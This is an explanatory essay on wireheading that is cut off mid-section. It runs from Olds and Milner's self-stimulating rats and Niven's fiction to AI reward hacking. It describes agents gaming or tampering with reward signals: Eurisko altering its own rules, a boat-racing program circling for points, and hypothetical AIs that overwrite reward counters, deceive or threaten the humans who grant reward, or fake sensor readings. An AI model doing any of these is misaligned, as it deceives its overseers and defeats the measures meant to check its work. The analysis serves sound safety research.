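# Wireheading: how it is defined, whether simulated worlds count, and whether it is a form of self-destruction

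## What wireheading is and where the idea came from

Wireheading happens when an animal, a person or a computer program raises the signal of its own success by taking control of how that signal is produced, without doing what the signal stood for. The standard example is a rat with a wire in its brain, pressing a lever that sends a current down the wire. The current excites the brain's reward circuits, which food, water and sex normally excite, without the rat getting any of them. Writers disagree about the exact conditions beyond this rough description, and some use the word for almost any kind of cheating.

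### The rat and the lever

The discovery was an accident. James Olds, a psychologist who had recently finished his doctorate at Harvard, joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in 1953 to study the mid-brain reticular system, an area involved in sleep. In one rat, the electrode missed its target and ended in a different nerve pathway. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, says that Olds came in on a Sunday to check the equipment, used a hand-held button to give the rat quarter-second bursts of current, and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had last been stimulated.

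Olds described the next tests in a 1956 article, which Thompson quotes at length. The experimenters could steer the rat from one corner of a box to another within five minutes by giving it a small shock for every step in the right direction. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms, where it would receive the current halfway down the right-hand arm. The rat learned to run to the halfway point, stopped there, and never went on to the food.

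In all of this the experimenter controlled the current. Olds then gave the rat control by putting it in a Skinner box, a chamber where an animal presses a lever and the experimenter counts the presses. After two to five minutes of learning, the rat stimulated itself about once every five seconds. After half an hour Olds switched the current off, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. When he switched the current back on, a single shock given without a lever press was enough to start the rat pressing again.

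Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, had taught Olds how to implant electrodes and stimulate through them, and the two published their results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. Each rat went into the lever box on two consecutive days. For three hours every press sent current into the electrode, and for another thirty minutes the lever did nothing. The experimenters scored the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. A site counted as rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on than off, punishing if it pressed less, and neutral if there was no difference. They found sites of all three sorts. When the electrode was in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, they called the reward's control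 over the animal "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward". The fastest pressing reached 1,920 responses an hour, according to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), and a rumour soon spread that the rats pressed until they starved.

X-ray images put the electrode tip in or near the septal area, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* points out that nobody verified its position definitively. It is also uncertain what the rats felt. Later neuroscientists suggested that the current may have produced "wanting" without "liking", so that the rats craved the stimulation but did not enjoy it. That possibility matters to anyone who thinks of wireheading as bliss, but it matters less to a definition, because the rats raised their reward signal without the usual causes of reward whether or not they enjoyed the result.

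### From fiction to artificial agents

The word "wirehead" appeared fifteen years after Olds and Milner's paper, but the fear behind it is older than both. In the 1930s, Olaf Stapledon wrote about a civilisation that collapses over skullcaps that stimulate the brain directly, and in 1963 Isaac Asimov worried that electrodes might bring an "addiction to end all addictions". The Next Web credits the word to a 1969 story by the American science fiction writer Larry Niven. According to *Organlegging* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the story was published as "The Organleggers" in the magazine *Galaxy* that January and retitled "Death by Ecstasy" in a collection later that year.

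In Niven's story, set in 2123, the detective Gil Hamilton finds his old friend Owen Jennison in an armchair, grinning, starved to death, with an implant in his skull that fed current to his pleasure centres. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) explains that in Niven's world "current" addicts have only themselves to blame, because everyone who gets the device, called a droud, knows beforehand that addiction will follow. Hamilton does not believe that his friend would have chosen this, and he discovers that somebody who wanted Jennison dead hooked him up so that he could not get away. The story that gave us the word therefore already includes both a person who takes over his own reward signal and a person whose reward signal is taken over by somebody else. Arguments about wireheading often shift from one case to the other.

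Computer science had an example of wireheading before it adopted the term. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could change its own working rules and goals to make discoveries. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reproduces Lenat's account of coming in some mornings to find the program "dead". During the night it had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, which meant it could meet its goal by doing nothing. Another time, a rule appeared in Eurisko that only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating.

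Omohundro later made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency. A system that understands how it works can also find the subsystems that measure its utility, and Omohundro warned of trouble when these become corrupt. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized the problem mathematically with the delusion box, a device between an agent and the world that lets the agent choose what it observes.

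In a one-page note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compared an agent using the delusion box with the rat. The rat raised its reward by pressing the bar. An agent built by reinforcement learning, which trains a program through numerical rewards, can likewise use the box to raise the reward it observes. Hibbard called this analogy precise. He added that no equally precise analogy exists for agents without a reward signal, and that the delusion box is merely a natural way to extend the idea to them.

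The word has since come to cover such different things that it is not much help in deciding whether a new case counts. LessWrong's *Wireheading*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for rationality and AI, gives a narrow sense, the artificial stimulation of the brain to produce pleasure, and a wide one that includes any method of producing "counterfeit utility". The essayist Brian Tomasik uses the word for faking reward signals, whether by drugs or by electricity. Yampolskiy also counts forged banknotes, hacked school grades and paid product reviews, on the ground that the people involved seek the reward directly and skip the productive work. The Next Web includes a program that played a boat-racing game by circling to collect items instead of finishing the course, although the program exploited the scoring without changing it.

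### The parts of an agent

As a simple example, suppose a farmer wants to keep a 100-litre tank full and installs a controller with a pump, a float that rises with the water, and a small mechanical arm for clearing debris. The controller is an agent in the usual sense in this field, meaning it predicts the effects of its possible actions and takes the one it scores highest.

| Part | What it is | In the tank machine |
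|---|---|---|
| World | Whatever the agent's actions can affect, in some state *s* | The water, the tank, the pipes, and also the float |
| Sensors | Devices that turn the state of the world into numbers | The float and the dial it moves |
| Observation | What reaches the agent at one step, *o* | A reading such as 70 litres |
| Reward | A number the agent receives at each step as a sign of how well it is doing, *r* | The reading divided by 100 |
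| Model of the world | The agent's estimate of the present state and of what each action would change | "50 litres now, 60 after one step of pumping" |
| Utility function | A rule that assigns a number to each outcome or history and so ranks them, *u* | The litres really in the tank, divided by 100 |
| Action | Something the agent can do, *a* | Pump, wait, or wedge the float at the top |

The intended goal is what the farmer wants, which is water in the tank. The float, the dial and the wire to the controller make up the measurement channel, which carries information about progress toward that goal. The float appears in both the first and second rows because a sensor is a physical object in the world it measures. An agent that can act on the world can therefore, in principle, act on its sensors, which makes wireheading possible.

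### Maximising reward and maximising a utility over states

The table lists both a reward function and a utility function, and an agent can be built to maximize either. The controller has ten steps, and the tank starts at 50 litres. Each step of pumping adds 10 litres until the tank is full. Wedging the float takes one step and fixes the reading at 100 from then on.

A reward-seeking agent, one whose aim is the reward itself, picks the actions with the highest expected total *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₀. If it pumps, the readings climb through 60, 70, 80 and 90 to 100 and stay there, for a total reward of 9.0. If it wedges the float at once, every reading is 100 and the total is 10.0, so it wedges the float. After that it has no reason to pump, because more water cannot raise a reading that is already at its maximum.

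If the controller instead maximises *u*(*s*₁) + *u*(*s*₂) + … + *u*(*s*₁₀), where *u* depends on the water in the tank, pumping still gives 9.0. Wedging the float and then waiting gives 5.0, since the model predicts that the level will stay at 50 litres whatever the dial shows. Wedging first and then pumping gives 8.5, because wedging wastes a step. This controller therefore pumps, although it has the same tank, float and arm as the reward-seeking controller and makes the same predictions about them.

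The contrast between the two controllers is real even though any machine computes its scores only from its inputs and memory. The controllers use identical information but rank the actions differently, because one adds up the readings it expects and the other adds up the water it expects. A wedged float breaks the link between readings and water, and an agent whose model includes that fact can take it into account before acting.

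Hibbard applies the same reasoning to himself. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict, from his model of the world, that the drug would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his wife, as he does now. He thinks agents with utility functions over a modelled world would naturally avoid wireheading in the same way.

This works only if the model is good enough. A controller with no notion of a jammed float would mistake a reading of 100 for a full tank and stop pumping. Hibbard grants the point, but thinks agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The utility function must also be about the right thing. If *u* ranks dial readings instead of water levels, the controller wedges the float just as the reward-seeking agent does, even though the number is called a utility.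 And in a real machine, *u* is itself stored code, which an action might alter.

### Four cases and five questions

Discussions of wireheading keep returning to four examples, and a definition that cannot deal with them is of little use.

- The stimulated rat presses a lever and raises its reward signal by current alone.
- The drug user does chemically what the rat does electrically. The kinship is physiological as well as figurative: heroin makes rats readier to stimulate the lateral hypothalamus, one of the sites that reward lever-pressing, as the review *Heroin and its metabolites* reports.
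- A person in an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device, floats in a tank and has any experiences he or she likes. Here the machine supplies a whole false world, and the pleasure follows from that, whereas the rat gets its reward with the cage still plainly in view.
- A program sets its own utility to the maximum by rewriting the code that computes it. It may not stop there. Yampolskiy describes the worry that such a machine would convert more and more matter into memory, so as to store an ever larger number.

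AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, describes a counter in the agent's head that shows how satisfied the agent is, and something that reaches in and turns the counter up. This image fits the rat and the program well but the experience machine poorly, because the machine doesn't touch the counter. The counter responds in the ordinary way to experiences that happen to be false. The image also leaves open whether the agent turned the counter up itself, as the rat did, or had it turned up by someone else, like Niven's dead man.

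Anyone judging a case therefore needs to ask first whose goal the agent misses, because a signal is false only relative to something it was supposed to track. When the controller wedges the float, it misses the farmer's goal, but whether it also misses a goal of its own depends on how the farmer built it. The next question is where the agent takes over the signal along the chain from the world through the sensors to the reward and the utility function.

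If it does so by living in a simulation, we must then decide whether that changes the verdict. Many people would consider friends and work inside a shared simulation real enough, but wouldn't say the same about a wedged float.

An agent that can wirehead may not prefer to, as the two tank controllers show, because its preference depends on what it maximises. It makes sense to ask whether the agent survives only after asking whether it would choose to wirehead. A rat may neglect its body, while a program that has overwritten its utility function can keep running for years. In the program's case, it is much less clear whether what keeps running is still the agent that made the choice.

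## First question: whose goal is being missed?

A 2012 definition of wireheading distinguishes an agent's true utility from its substitute utility. True utility is the correct score for the real state of affairs. Substitute utility is the score the agent works with, which it computes from its model of the world. The agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between the two. It wireheads *itself* if it creates such gaps or looks for them.

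### The conditions one by one

The definition applies only to agents, and it treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when it has better models and better scoring. A rock has none, a bacterium that turns toward sugar has a little, and a human being has a great deal. The float valve in a water tank predicts nothing, so a stuck float is a malfunction rather than wireheading.

Agents use a substitute utility because the true one is too hard to compute. An animal can't work out how many descendants a meal will bring it, but it can taste whether the meal is sweet. People seem to stack several substitutes on top of one another. This does no harm as long as the substitutes rise and fall with the true utility.

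They can come apart in two ways. Write *u* for the true utility function, *v* for the substitute, *s* for the real state of the world and *m* for the agent's model of it. The gap is then

*v*(*m*) − *u*(*s*) = [*v*(*m*) − *v*(*s*)] + [*v*(*s*) − *u*(*s*)].

The first bracket is the error in the agent's record of the world, and the second is the error in what it counts as good. In a computer, the agent's program reads its utility function from one place in memory and its record of the world from another, then applies the function to the record. Overwriting the function changes *v*, and overwriting the record changes *m*.

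Suppose the farmer's tank holds 50 litres and its controller looks one step ahead.

| Act | True utility (litres ÷ 100) | Substitute utility (reading ÷ 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Wedge the float | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Wedging the float scores 1.00 on the substitute utility but 0.50 on the true utility, while pumping scores 0.60 on both. A controller that wedges the float exploits the gap between the two utilities, because wedging ranks first only as a result of that gap. A float fitted two litres too high also creates a systematic gap, since every reading is off by 0.02. But the controller doesn't exploit this gap, because at 50 litres it pumps just as it would with an accurate float.

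The 0.50 in the last row can arise in either way. If the controller correctly estimates that the tank is half empty but scores only the reading, the whole gap is in the second bracket. If it scores the water but treats the dial as accurate, the whole gap is in the first. The definition counts both, although fixing one would not fix the other.

To wirehead itself, an agent has to create the gaps or search for them. The definition puts "deliberately" in brackets, so it is unclear whether the agent must do this intentionally. People regularly interpret evidence in their own favour and explain away whatever doesn't suit them, which makes them feel better than the facts warrant. If gaps created or sought unintentionally count, nearly everyone wireheads themselves a little every day. Otherwise, someone with too high an opinion of himself may be mildly wireheaded but has not wireheaded himself.

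The murdered man in Niven's story fits the definition less well. Other people created the gap in his case, so he did not wirehead himself, which seems right. But he couldn't get away from the current, so he wasn't exploiting anything either, and on a strict reading he was never wireheaded at all. The definition would be better with a weaker verb than "exploits", one that also covers an agent whose substitute utility somebody else keeps at its maximum.

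### What could make a utility the true one

The definition does not specify what "true" means. It could refer to what a designer intended, what a feeling evolved to do, what the agent values on reflection, or the function the agent actually computes.

For machines, the natural choice is the designer's intention. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines an AI whose reward depends entirely on whether a human tester presses a button, and which tricks the tester into pressing it. If the AI's owners wanted an honest assessment, this is wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the owners want out of the building, and pressing the button gets rid of him, the same behavior gives the owners exactly what they wanted. Armstrong concludes that wireheading is not a natural category and exists only relative to some desired goal. The inspector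 has a goal too, and relative to his goal the AI has ruined the test. Anyone applying this standard therefore has to specify whose intention they are using.

Nobody designed the rat or the drug user, and natural selection is a poor stand-in for a designer. If reproductive success is the true utility and pleasure the substitute, then sex with contraception, diet soda and pornography all count as wireheading. Even these classifications are unreliable, because condoms prevent disease and help some relationships begin that otherwise never would, and both effects can raise a person's reproductive success. The standard also implies, absurdly, that a man who could pay a surrogate mother $10,000 to bear his child ought to spend everything he has on surrogates, and that he is wireheading if he buys a car instead.

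Hardly anyone aims to spread their genes. Parental love evolved because it helped to spread genes, but a mother's love for her child is not a flawed attempt to spread hers. A couple who use contraception because they want sex without a baby are getting what they want. Contraception is therefore evidence against the evolutionary reading and in favour of one that starts from what people themselves want.

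At the other extreme, the true utility could be whatever function the agent computes, or whatever its choices reveal. The second version is common in economics. As *Are wireheads happy?* explains, choosing X over Y makes X the higher-utility option by definition, so utility in this sense tracks what an agent wants, which may differ from what it likes. A rat that prefers the lever to its food then gets as much real utility as it can. But this reading can fit any behaviour. If we assign 1 to the outcome an agent actually brought about and 0 to all others, every agent has maximised its utility, so we can't use this reading to decide which agents have missed their goals.

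### The program and the divided person

The computed function is still the right description of what goes on inside a program. A program that seizes its reward signal does what it was defined to do, and no part of it has a conflicting goal. The result is a failure only relative to what its programmers intended. In the human cases, one part of a person is satisfied at the expense of others. Usually the satisfied part values simple pleasure, while the others want something from the outside world. The person in an experience machine does get a rich and complicated life, but none of the effects on the world that he or she may also have wanted.

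This difference settles much of the question about "true". To identify the true goal, the judge has to look to the people who built it in the case of a program, and to the rest of the person in the case of a human.

Programmers can easily give an AI a goal they didn't intend. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid. Suppose a designer wants an AI living in this grid to maximise the number of gliders. The AI senses only the few cells that touch its screen, and no quantity computed from those cells alone seems to match the number of gliders outside. The designer must therefore have the AI model the whole grid and count the gliders in the model. A small error in the model can then lead the AI to maximise something else.

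A machine may also have no explicit utility function. A brain-like network might reliably produce gliders in many different environments even though no part of it counts them. A judge can still say that such a machine missed the goal its designer intended, but may be unable to say which number it was pursuing instead.

A heroin addict is the clearest case of a divided person. Users' motives differ: some want to feel good, some want to feel nothing, and some can't bear to go without the drug. Those in the last group are no more seeking pleasure than someone who takes an aspirin for a headache. Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting on Armstrong's post, argues that addicts often know what they are doing and choose it. In Worley's view, it feels to addicts like getting what they want, and it looks like wireheading only to an outsider who rejects their values. Armstrong mostly agrees, but replies that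 at other moments addicts prefer not to have the drug. He says his own much milder addiction, to news, has led him to do things he didn't want to do before, during or after doing them.

Psychologists call a desire ego-syntonic if the person accepts it as his own and ego-dystonic if he experiences it as foreign. A drug user who weeps as he injects disowns his craving. His case fits the definition well, because the things he endorses are the true utility and the craving is the substitute. A user who could leave the drug alone whenever it threatened his family or his work would fall outside the definition. The line is not sharp, though, and the endorsed desire isn't always the better guide. People adopt ideals they have never thought through, and an impulse they are ashamed of may save them from those ideals.

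### Values before and after

Wireheading could change a person's considered values. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* points out in a note that someone may not want the stimulation now, but after others force it on him, he may want even more strongly that it never stop. He would have suffered a disaster by his earlier values but been lucky by his later ones.

The later values shouldn't win just because only the later person knows what wireheading is like. A man who refuses sushi because he expects it to taste nasty, then tries it at a friend's urging and loves it, has learned that he was wrong. Another man refuses an electrode even though he expects to enjoy it enormously, gets one anyway and won't part with it. He was right about the pleasure, so he learned nothing that bore on his reasons for refusing, and he wants to keep the electrode because the current changed what he wanted.

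The same argument is stronger in a darker version of the example, in which a surgeon rewires someone to feel constant agony and to seek it again whenever it stops. This victim, too, would insist on staying as he is, but hardly anybody would take that as proof that he had been wrong to want to avoid the operation. It is hard to see why later approval should prove any more in the pleasant case.

The better rule is to use the values a person holds at the moment of choosing. Tomasik's *How likely is wireheading* relies on the same rule when it suggests that a clever agent may refuse to wirehead because doing so would lower its goal satisfaction as judged by its current beliefs and values. Hibbard refuses methamphetamine for the same sort of reason. But people also revise their values in light of new evidence, and a judge who always goes by the earlier values will treat an honest change of mind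 as a kind of damage. The judge therefore has to establish how the values changed, which takes more than knowing which came first.

### The hedonist and the family man

Suppose a woman concludes after years of thought that pleasure is the only thing she values. She pays a surgeon to put an electrode in her brain, and it gives her a great deal of pleasure. Pleasure is her true utility, so there is no gap for her to exploit, and under the 2012 definition she is not a wirehead despite the electrode.

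This is the most damaging counterexample to the definition, at least if a definition should respect how people use a word. Someone who stimulates her own brain for the good feeling, and gets it, seems to be the clearest case of wireheading. Defenders can reply that the definition is meant to explain what is wrong with wireheading, and that the two sides need not disagree about anything important. Both can accept that it is bad to follow a simplified version of one's values where it conflicts with the full version, and that someone who lies on a bed all day with the current on is almost always doing this. A depressed patient who uses an electrode to lift her mood and then goes about her ordinary life is not doing this.

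Defenders also have a less comfortable reply: the hedonist is probably wrong about herself. Most people who look closely find that they care about things besides pleasure, and she is unlikely to be so different. This is reasonable as a claim about probabilities, but it would be dangerous to treat it as a rule, because if every sincere hedonist counts as mistaken, no one's report could be evidence against the definition.

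Neuroscience may give a reason to count the hedonist as wireheaded after all. *Are wireheads happy?* warns that someone who has the operation may not end up happy, and may only want very badly to keep the circuit running. A hedonist in that position would have craving instead of the pleasure she wanted, so she would be wireheaded by her own standard. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* raises the same worry but treats it as reasonable to assume that people could learn what they are stimulating and choose pleasure. If they do, the hedonist again falls outside the definition, and her case supports a rival definition based on method, under which anyone who directly excites the reward circuits is wireheading, whatever they value.

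The rival definition fails on the case of Stan. Stan loves his family, wants them to be safe, and is happy when he knows that they are. He mistakenly thinks that he is really after the happiness and that his family's safety is a means to it. A mad scientist, Master Menace, kidnaps him and gives him a choice. Menace will either kill the family and brainwash Stan into believing they are alive, or give the family a billion dollars and brainwash him into believing they are dead. Either way, Menace will erase Stan's memory of choosing and keep him locked up so that he can never find out the truth. Stan chooses to have his family killed and lives on contentedly.

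Stan uses no electrode, and his happiness arises from his beliefs in the usual way, so a definition based on method doesn't count him as a wirehead. Neither does the choice-based reading of "true", on which choosing the false belief means he preferred it. Yet Stan has plainly swapped what he cared about for the feeling that used to come with it. He meets even the stricter condition for wireheading himself, because he created the gap on purpose. The considered-values reading explains what went wrong better than the other readings do.

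The definition also has a consequence that some readers will dislike. A man who cared only about his own contentment could make the same choice without wireheading. He would be a murderer, but he would not have failed by his own standards, which the definition requires.

### Is the definition too broad?

Armstrong later made the opposite objection in *Defining AI wireheading*, calling the definition "too general", almost as general as saying that every Goodhart failure is wireheading. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Armstrong accepts that wireheading always involves maximising a stand-in for the real objective, but denies that every pursuit of a stand-in is wireheading. For example, when schools teach to the test, pupils still memorise facts and practise skills, which is the kind of thing teachers would have them do anyway.

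Armstrong's other example is an AI that is given the task of raising air pressure and does so by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. The pressure really has gone up, but the AI has badly failed its makers, who wanted better weather. Armstrong doubts that this is wireheading. The two-utility definition would count it as wireheading if the AI's model left out the air's composition. His own definition excludes it because it requires the agent to manipulate a narrow measurement channel.

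The definition also covers stranger cases, and including them leaves the word with very little meaning. A man who loves sweets but has persuaded himself that nutrition is the only reason to eat, and who chokes down health food he hates, satisfies the definition. Someone who judges acts only by their results might also apply it to a person who refuses to lie even when a lie would save lives. On that view, the ban on lying is a useful rule of thumb, and the honest person has mistaken it for morality itself.

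The definition's breadth does make it useful in some ways. It covers Stan and the self-deceiver, who touch no reward circuit. It also makes sense of wireheading in agents without a reward signal, where Hibbard could find no precise analogy with the rat. One commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* doubts that finer distinctions are worth making, because the remedy is always to make the reward match the real goal. The reply was that different failures may need different remedies, and the tank example supports this. A tamper-proof float would stop the controller from wedging it, but wouldn't help if the farmer had asked for the wrong water level. Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher, avoids the word "wireheading" in his comment. He prefers "reward hacking", which he divides into gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in how the reward is computed, and tampering, where it modifies the process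 that computes it.

The objection that the definition is too broad is fair if the definition is meant to be complete. A gap between the goal and its substitute is better treated as necessary for wireheading but not sufficient.

### A test for a judge

A judge can apply the definition in four steps.

1. Name the goal and its owner. For a machine this is normally what its designers or operators intended. For a person it is what he or she valued, on reflection, when making the choice. The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the act under judgment, or the agent can never fail.
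2. Identify what the agent was actually raising, such as a reading, a feeling or a belief.
3. Compare the act with the alternatives the agent had. It should do well on the substitute and worse than some alternative on the goal.
4. Ask whether the agent would have done the same thing if the gap had been closed. If it would, it was not exploiting the gap. If the agent also made the gap or looked for it, it wireheaded itself.

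The choice made in the first step changes the verdict on most of the cases above.

| Case | By the designer's or evolution's goal | By considered values | By the function computed or the choice made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking controller wedges its float | Wireheaded | No such values to consult | Not wireheaded |
| Couple use contraception | Usually wireheaded | Not wireheaded | Not wireheaded |
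| Heroin user who wants to stop | Wireheaded | Wireheaded | Not wireheaded |
| Convinced hedonist with a working electrode | Wireheaded | Not wireheaded | Not wireheaded |
| Stan | Wireheaded | Wireheaded | Not wireheaded |

Some cases stay open even after we decide whose goal counts. A heroin user may remain evenly divided even after reflection. Nobody has a reliable way to check whether the hedonist is right about herself. A machine's makers may have disagreed about what they wanted, or never thought about the situation it ended up in. The AI that pumps out carbon dioxide passes every step of the test if its makers wanted breathable air, even though it hasn't tampered with the barometers.

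## Second question: where is the signal taken over?

Armstrong's own definition, in *Defining AI wireheading*, depends on which part of the world the agent interferes with. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards some goal *G*, it manipulates a narrow channel that somebody set up to measure *G*, and the channel stops measuring *G* as a result. The agent's makers may never have written *G* down.

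A tank controller that scrapes weed off its float is manipulating the measurement channel, but it isn't wireheading, because the reading becomes more accurate. A controller that wedges the float and then fills the tank anyway is harder to classify. Filling the tank serves the farmer's goal, so on a strict reading of the definition the controller isn't wireheading, even though the farmer has lost his only gauge. It seems better to judge the wedging and the filling as separate acts.

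Many writers diagram one particular set-up and define wireheading as breaking one particular link in it. Armstrong thinks this approach is correct but doesn't cover every case. Under his definition, whoever judges a case must find the channel and decide whether it is narrow.

### The weather machine

Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising the air pressure. Barometers measure the pressure, people use the readings to decide on the reward, and a wire carries their decision to a counter inside the AI. The AI can interfere at any point in this chain.

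| What the AI does | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites its reward counter | Wireheading | The number no longer depends on anything outside the AI |
| Alters the wire that feeds the counter | Wireheading | The counter works, but it adds up a signal the AI supplies |
| Threatens the people who set the reward | Wireheading | Their statements now reflect their fear instead of the weather |
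| Sets every barometer to a record high | Wireheading | The people honestly pass on false readings |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | Wireheading | The readings are correct, but only for the air in the domes |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Not wireheading | The AI has altered the whole atmosphere, which is too large to be a measurement channel |

The further out the AI interferes, the more of the channel still works properly. When it overwrites the counter, the true pressure reading still travels the length of the wire but has no effect. When it builds domes, every instrument is accurate and everybody is honest, and the readings mislead only because nobody cares about the air in the domes. Armstrong can call building domes wireheading because he treats a barometer's immediate surroundings as part of the channel.

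Only the word "narrow" keeps the carbon dioxide case from counting as wireheading, so the verdict depends on what "narrow" means. The makers wanted better weather, and in an atmosphere full of carbon dioxide, high pressure would no longer be a sign of it. The barometers still work, but relative to that goal they have stopped measuring *G*, as have the barometers under the domes.

### How narrow is narrow?

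Armstrong says that the measuring system must be, in some sense, "much smaller" than the thing it measures, but gives no figure. Ten thousand domes of ten cubic metres each hold 10⁵ cubic metres of air, which weighs about 10⁵ kg. The atmosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁸ kg. Raising the pressure in the domes by one per cent takes about a tonne of air. Raising the pressure at the Earth's surface by one per cent takes about fifty trillion tonnes of gas, because it means adding one per cent to the weight of the whole atmosphere. Any sensible threshold would separate these two acts, so this example doesn't need an exact figure. The difference in scale also explains why an AI that is after the readings would prefer the domes.

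Larger domes are harder to classify. Armstrong points out that a single dome around the planet, with extra air pumped in, would not be wireheading. If the small domes grow until they merge, clear wireheading gradually becomes clearly something else, so there must be doubtful cases in between. If the ten thousand barometers were evenly spaced over the globe, their domes would not touch until each had a radius of more than 110 kilometres. Domes with a radius of 10 kilometres would cover only about 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, but people tend to put barometers near where they live, so a large share of humanity might be inside. If the makers wanted better weather for people, and not a heavier atmosphere for its own sake, these domes could do much of what they asked for. Narrowness therefore depends on what the goal is about, and can't be measured in kilograms or square kilometres alone.

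One commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* argues that the growing domes are not a version of the paradox of the heap, the puzzle about how many grains we can take from a heap before it stops being one, because a small change in an agent's goal can make a large change in its best plan. An AI that maximises readings builds the smallest domes that cover the instruments, because each further cubic metre takes more air without raising the readings. An AI that maximises the pressure of the whole atmosphere has no reason to build walls around parts of it. According to the commenter, no reasonably simple goal between these two leads to medium-sized domes.

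The commenter is right about those two goals, and combining them doesn't lead to medium-sized domes either. An AI with both goals would build small domes for the readings and put the rest of its effort into the atmosphere. But "raise the pressure in every town" is also a simple goal, and it leads to domes the size of towns. An AI might also build larger domes than it needs because small ones would look suspicious. And Armstrong's definition applies to acts, so anyone who finds a medium-sized dome still has to decide whether building it was wireheading, however unlikely it was to be built.

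The reply suggests a better test than the size of the domes, which is to move the barometers. If the AI then moves its domes to follow them, its goal was the readings, and if it leaves the domes over the towns, its goal was something else.

As another alternative to size, a commenter on Armstrong's earlier post proposed that a wireheaded agent has set its reward to the maximum, so that the reward no longer responds to changes in the outside world. This works well for the counter, and for domes with a steady pressure inside, because a storm outside would not change the number. In the carbon dioxide case, a storm would still move every barometer. Armstrong accepted the idea but added that the maximal reward must not be what we actually want.

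### Teaching to the test and the boat that went in circles

Armstrong does not count ordinary teaching to the test as wireheading, but he allows that extreme cases can qualify. An example would be a headmaster who changes students' wrong answers after the exam, since he only alters a few sheets of paper and nobody learns anything.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known borderline case, a real program trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its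 laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The Next Web counted this as wireheading. Armstrong thinks it probably isn't, because the world of the game is not very rich, and driving around hitting targets is what the boat is for. He would be more willing to call it wireheading if a program did the same thing in some corner of SimCity, where the score is meant to reflect taxes, population, amenities and much else about a city. The program would be doing the same thing in both games, without touching the code that keeps the score. His verdict changes because the goal is broader in SimCity, which makes the circling look narrow by comparison. This usage is reasonable, but careful judges could easily disagree about how rich a game has to be.

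### Gaming and tampering

Tom Everitt divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering, which avoids that difficulty. The boat's behavior is gaming because it exploits the scoring without modifying it, and it would also be gaming in SimCity.

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide tampering further by what the agent modifies. Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

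*R* = *a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so *a* starts at +1 and *b* at −1. Both numbers are stored in a computer program that is part of the agent's world, and the agent can flip the sign of either by standing on a certain square. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. If the agent first tampers with the reward function by flipping the sign of *b*, the same three objects give a reward of 1 + 2 = 3, although they are still worth −1 to the user.

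In another version, the agent learns the values of *a* and *b* from feedback. It can ask an expert, who tells it what the user wants, or a fool, who is happy with anything. Asking the fool usually earns the agent more reward, and doing so is feedback tampering. In yet another version, the agent can tamper with the input to the reward function by sticking fake diamonds over its field of view.

Everitt and Hutter find the incentive to tamper by drawing a causal influence diagram. This is a network of arrows running from causes to effects, with the agent's actions at one end and its rewards at the other. An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its actions, and it gains only by influencing what lies upstream of its rewards. Anything on a path from an action to a reward is therefore something the agent may have reason to control. The reward-seeking tank controller has two such paths:

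- pump → water → reading → reward
- wedge → float → reading → reward

The float lies on a path to the reward, so the controller has an incentive to tamper with it. In the diagram for a controller that scores the water itself, the reading affects the score only through the controller's next action, which changes the water. When an object can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent gains from influencing that object only by getting better information from it. This controller therefore has no reason to wedge its float and benefits from keeping it accurate.

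The reward-seeking controller's two paths look alike in the diagram, so the diagram doesn't show which one the farmer objects to. Somebody has to decide that water is the goal and the float is only a gauge. Once they have, they can use the diagram to see, before building the agent, where it would gain by interfering.

### Parts within reach

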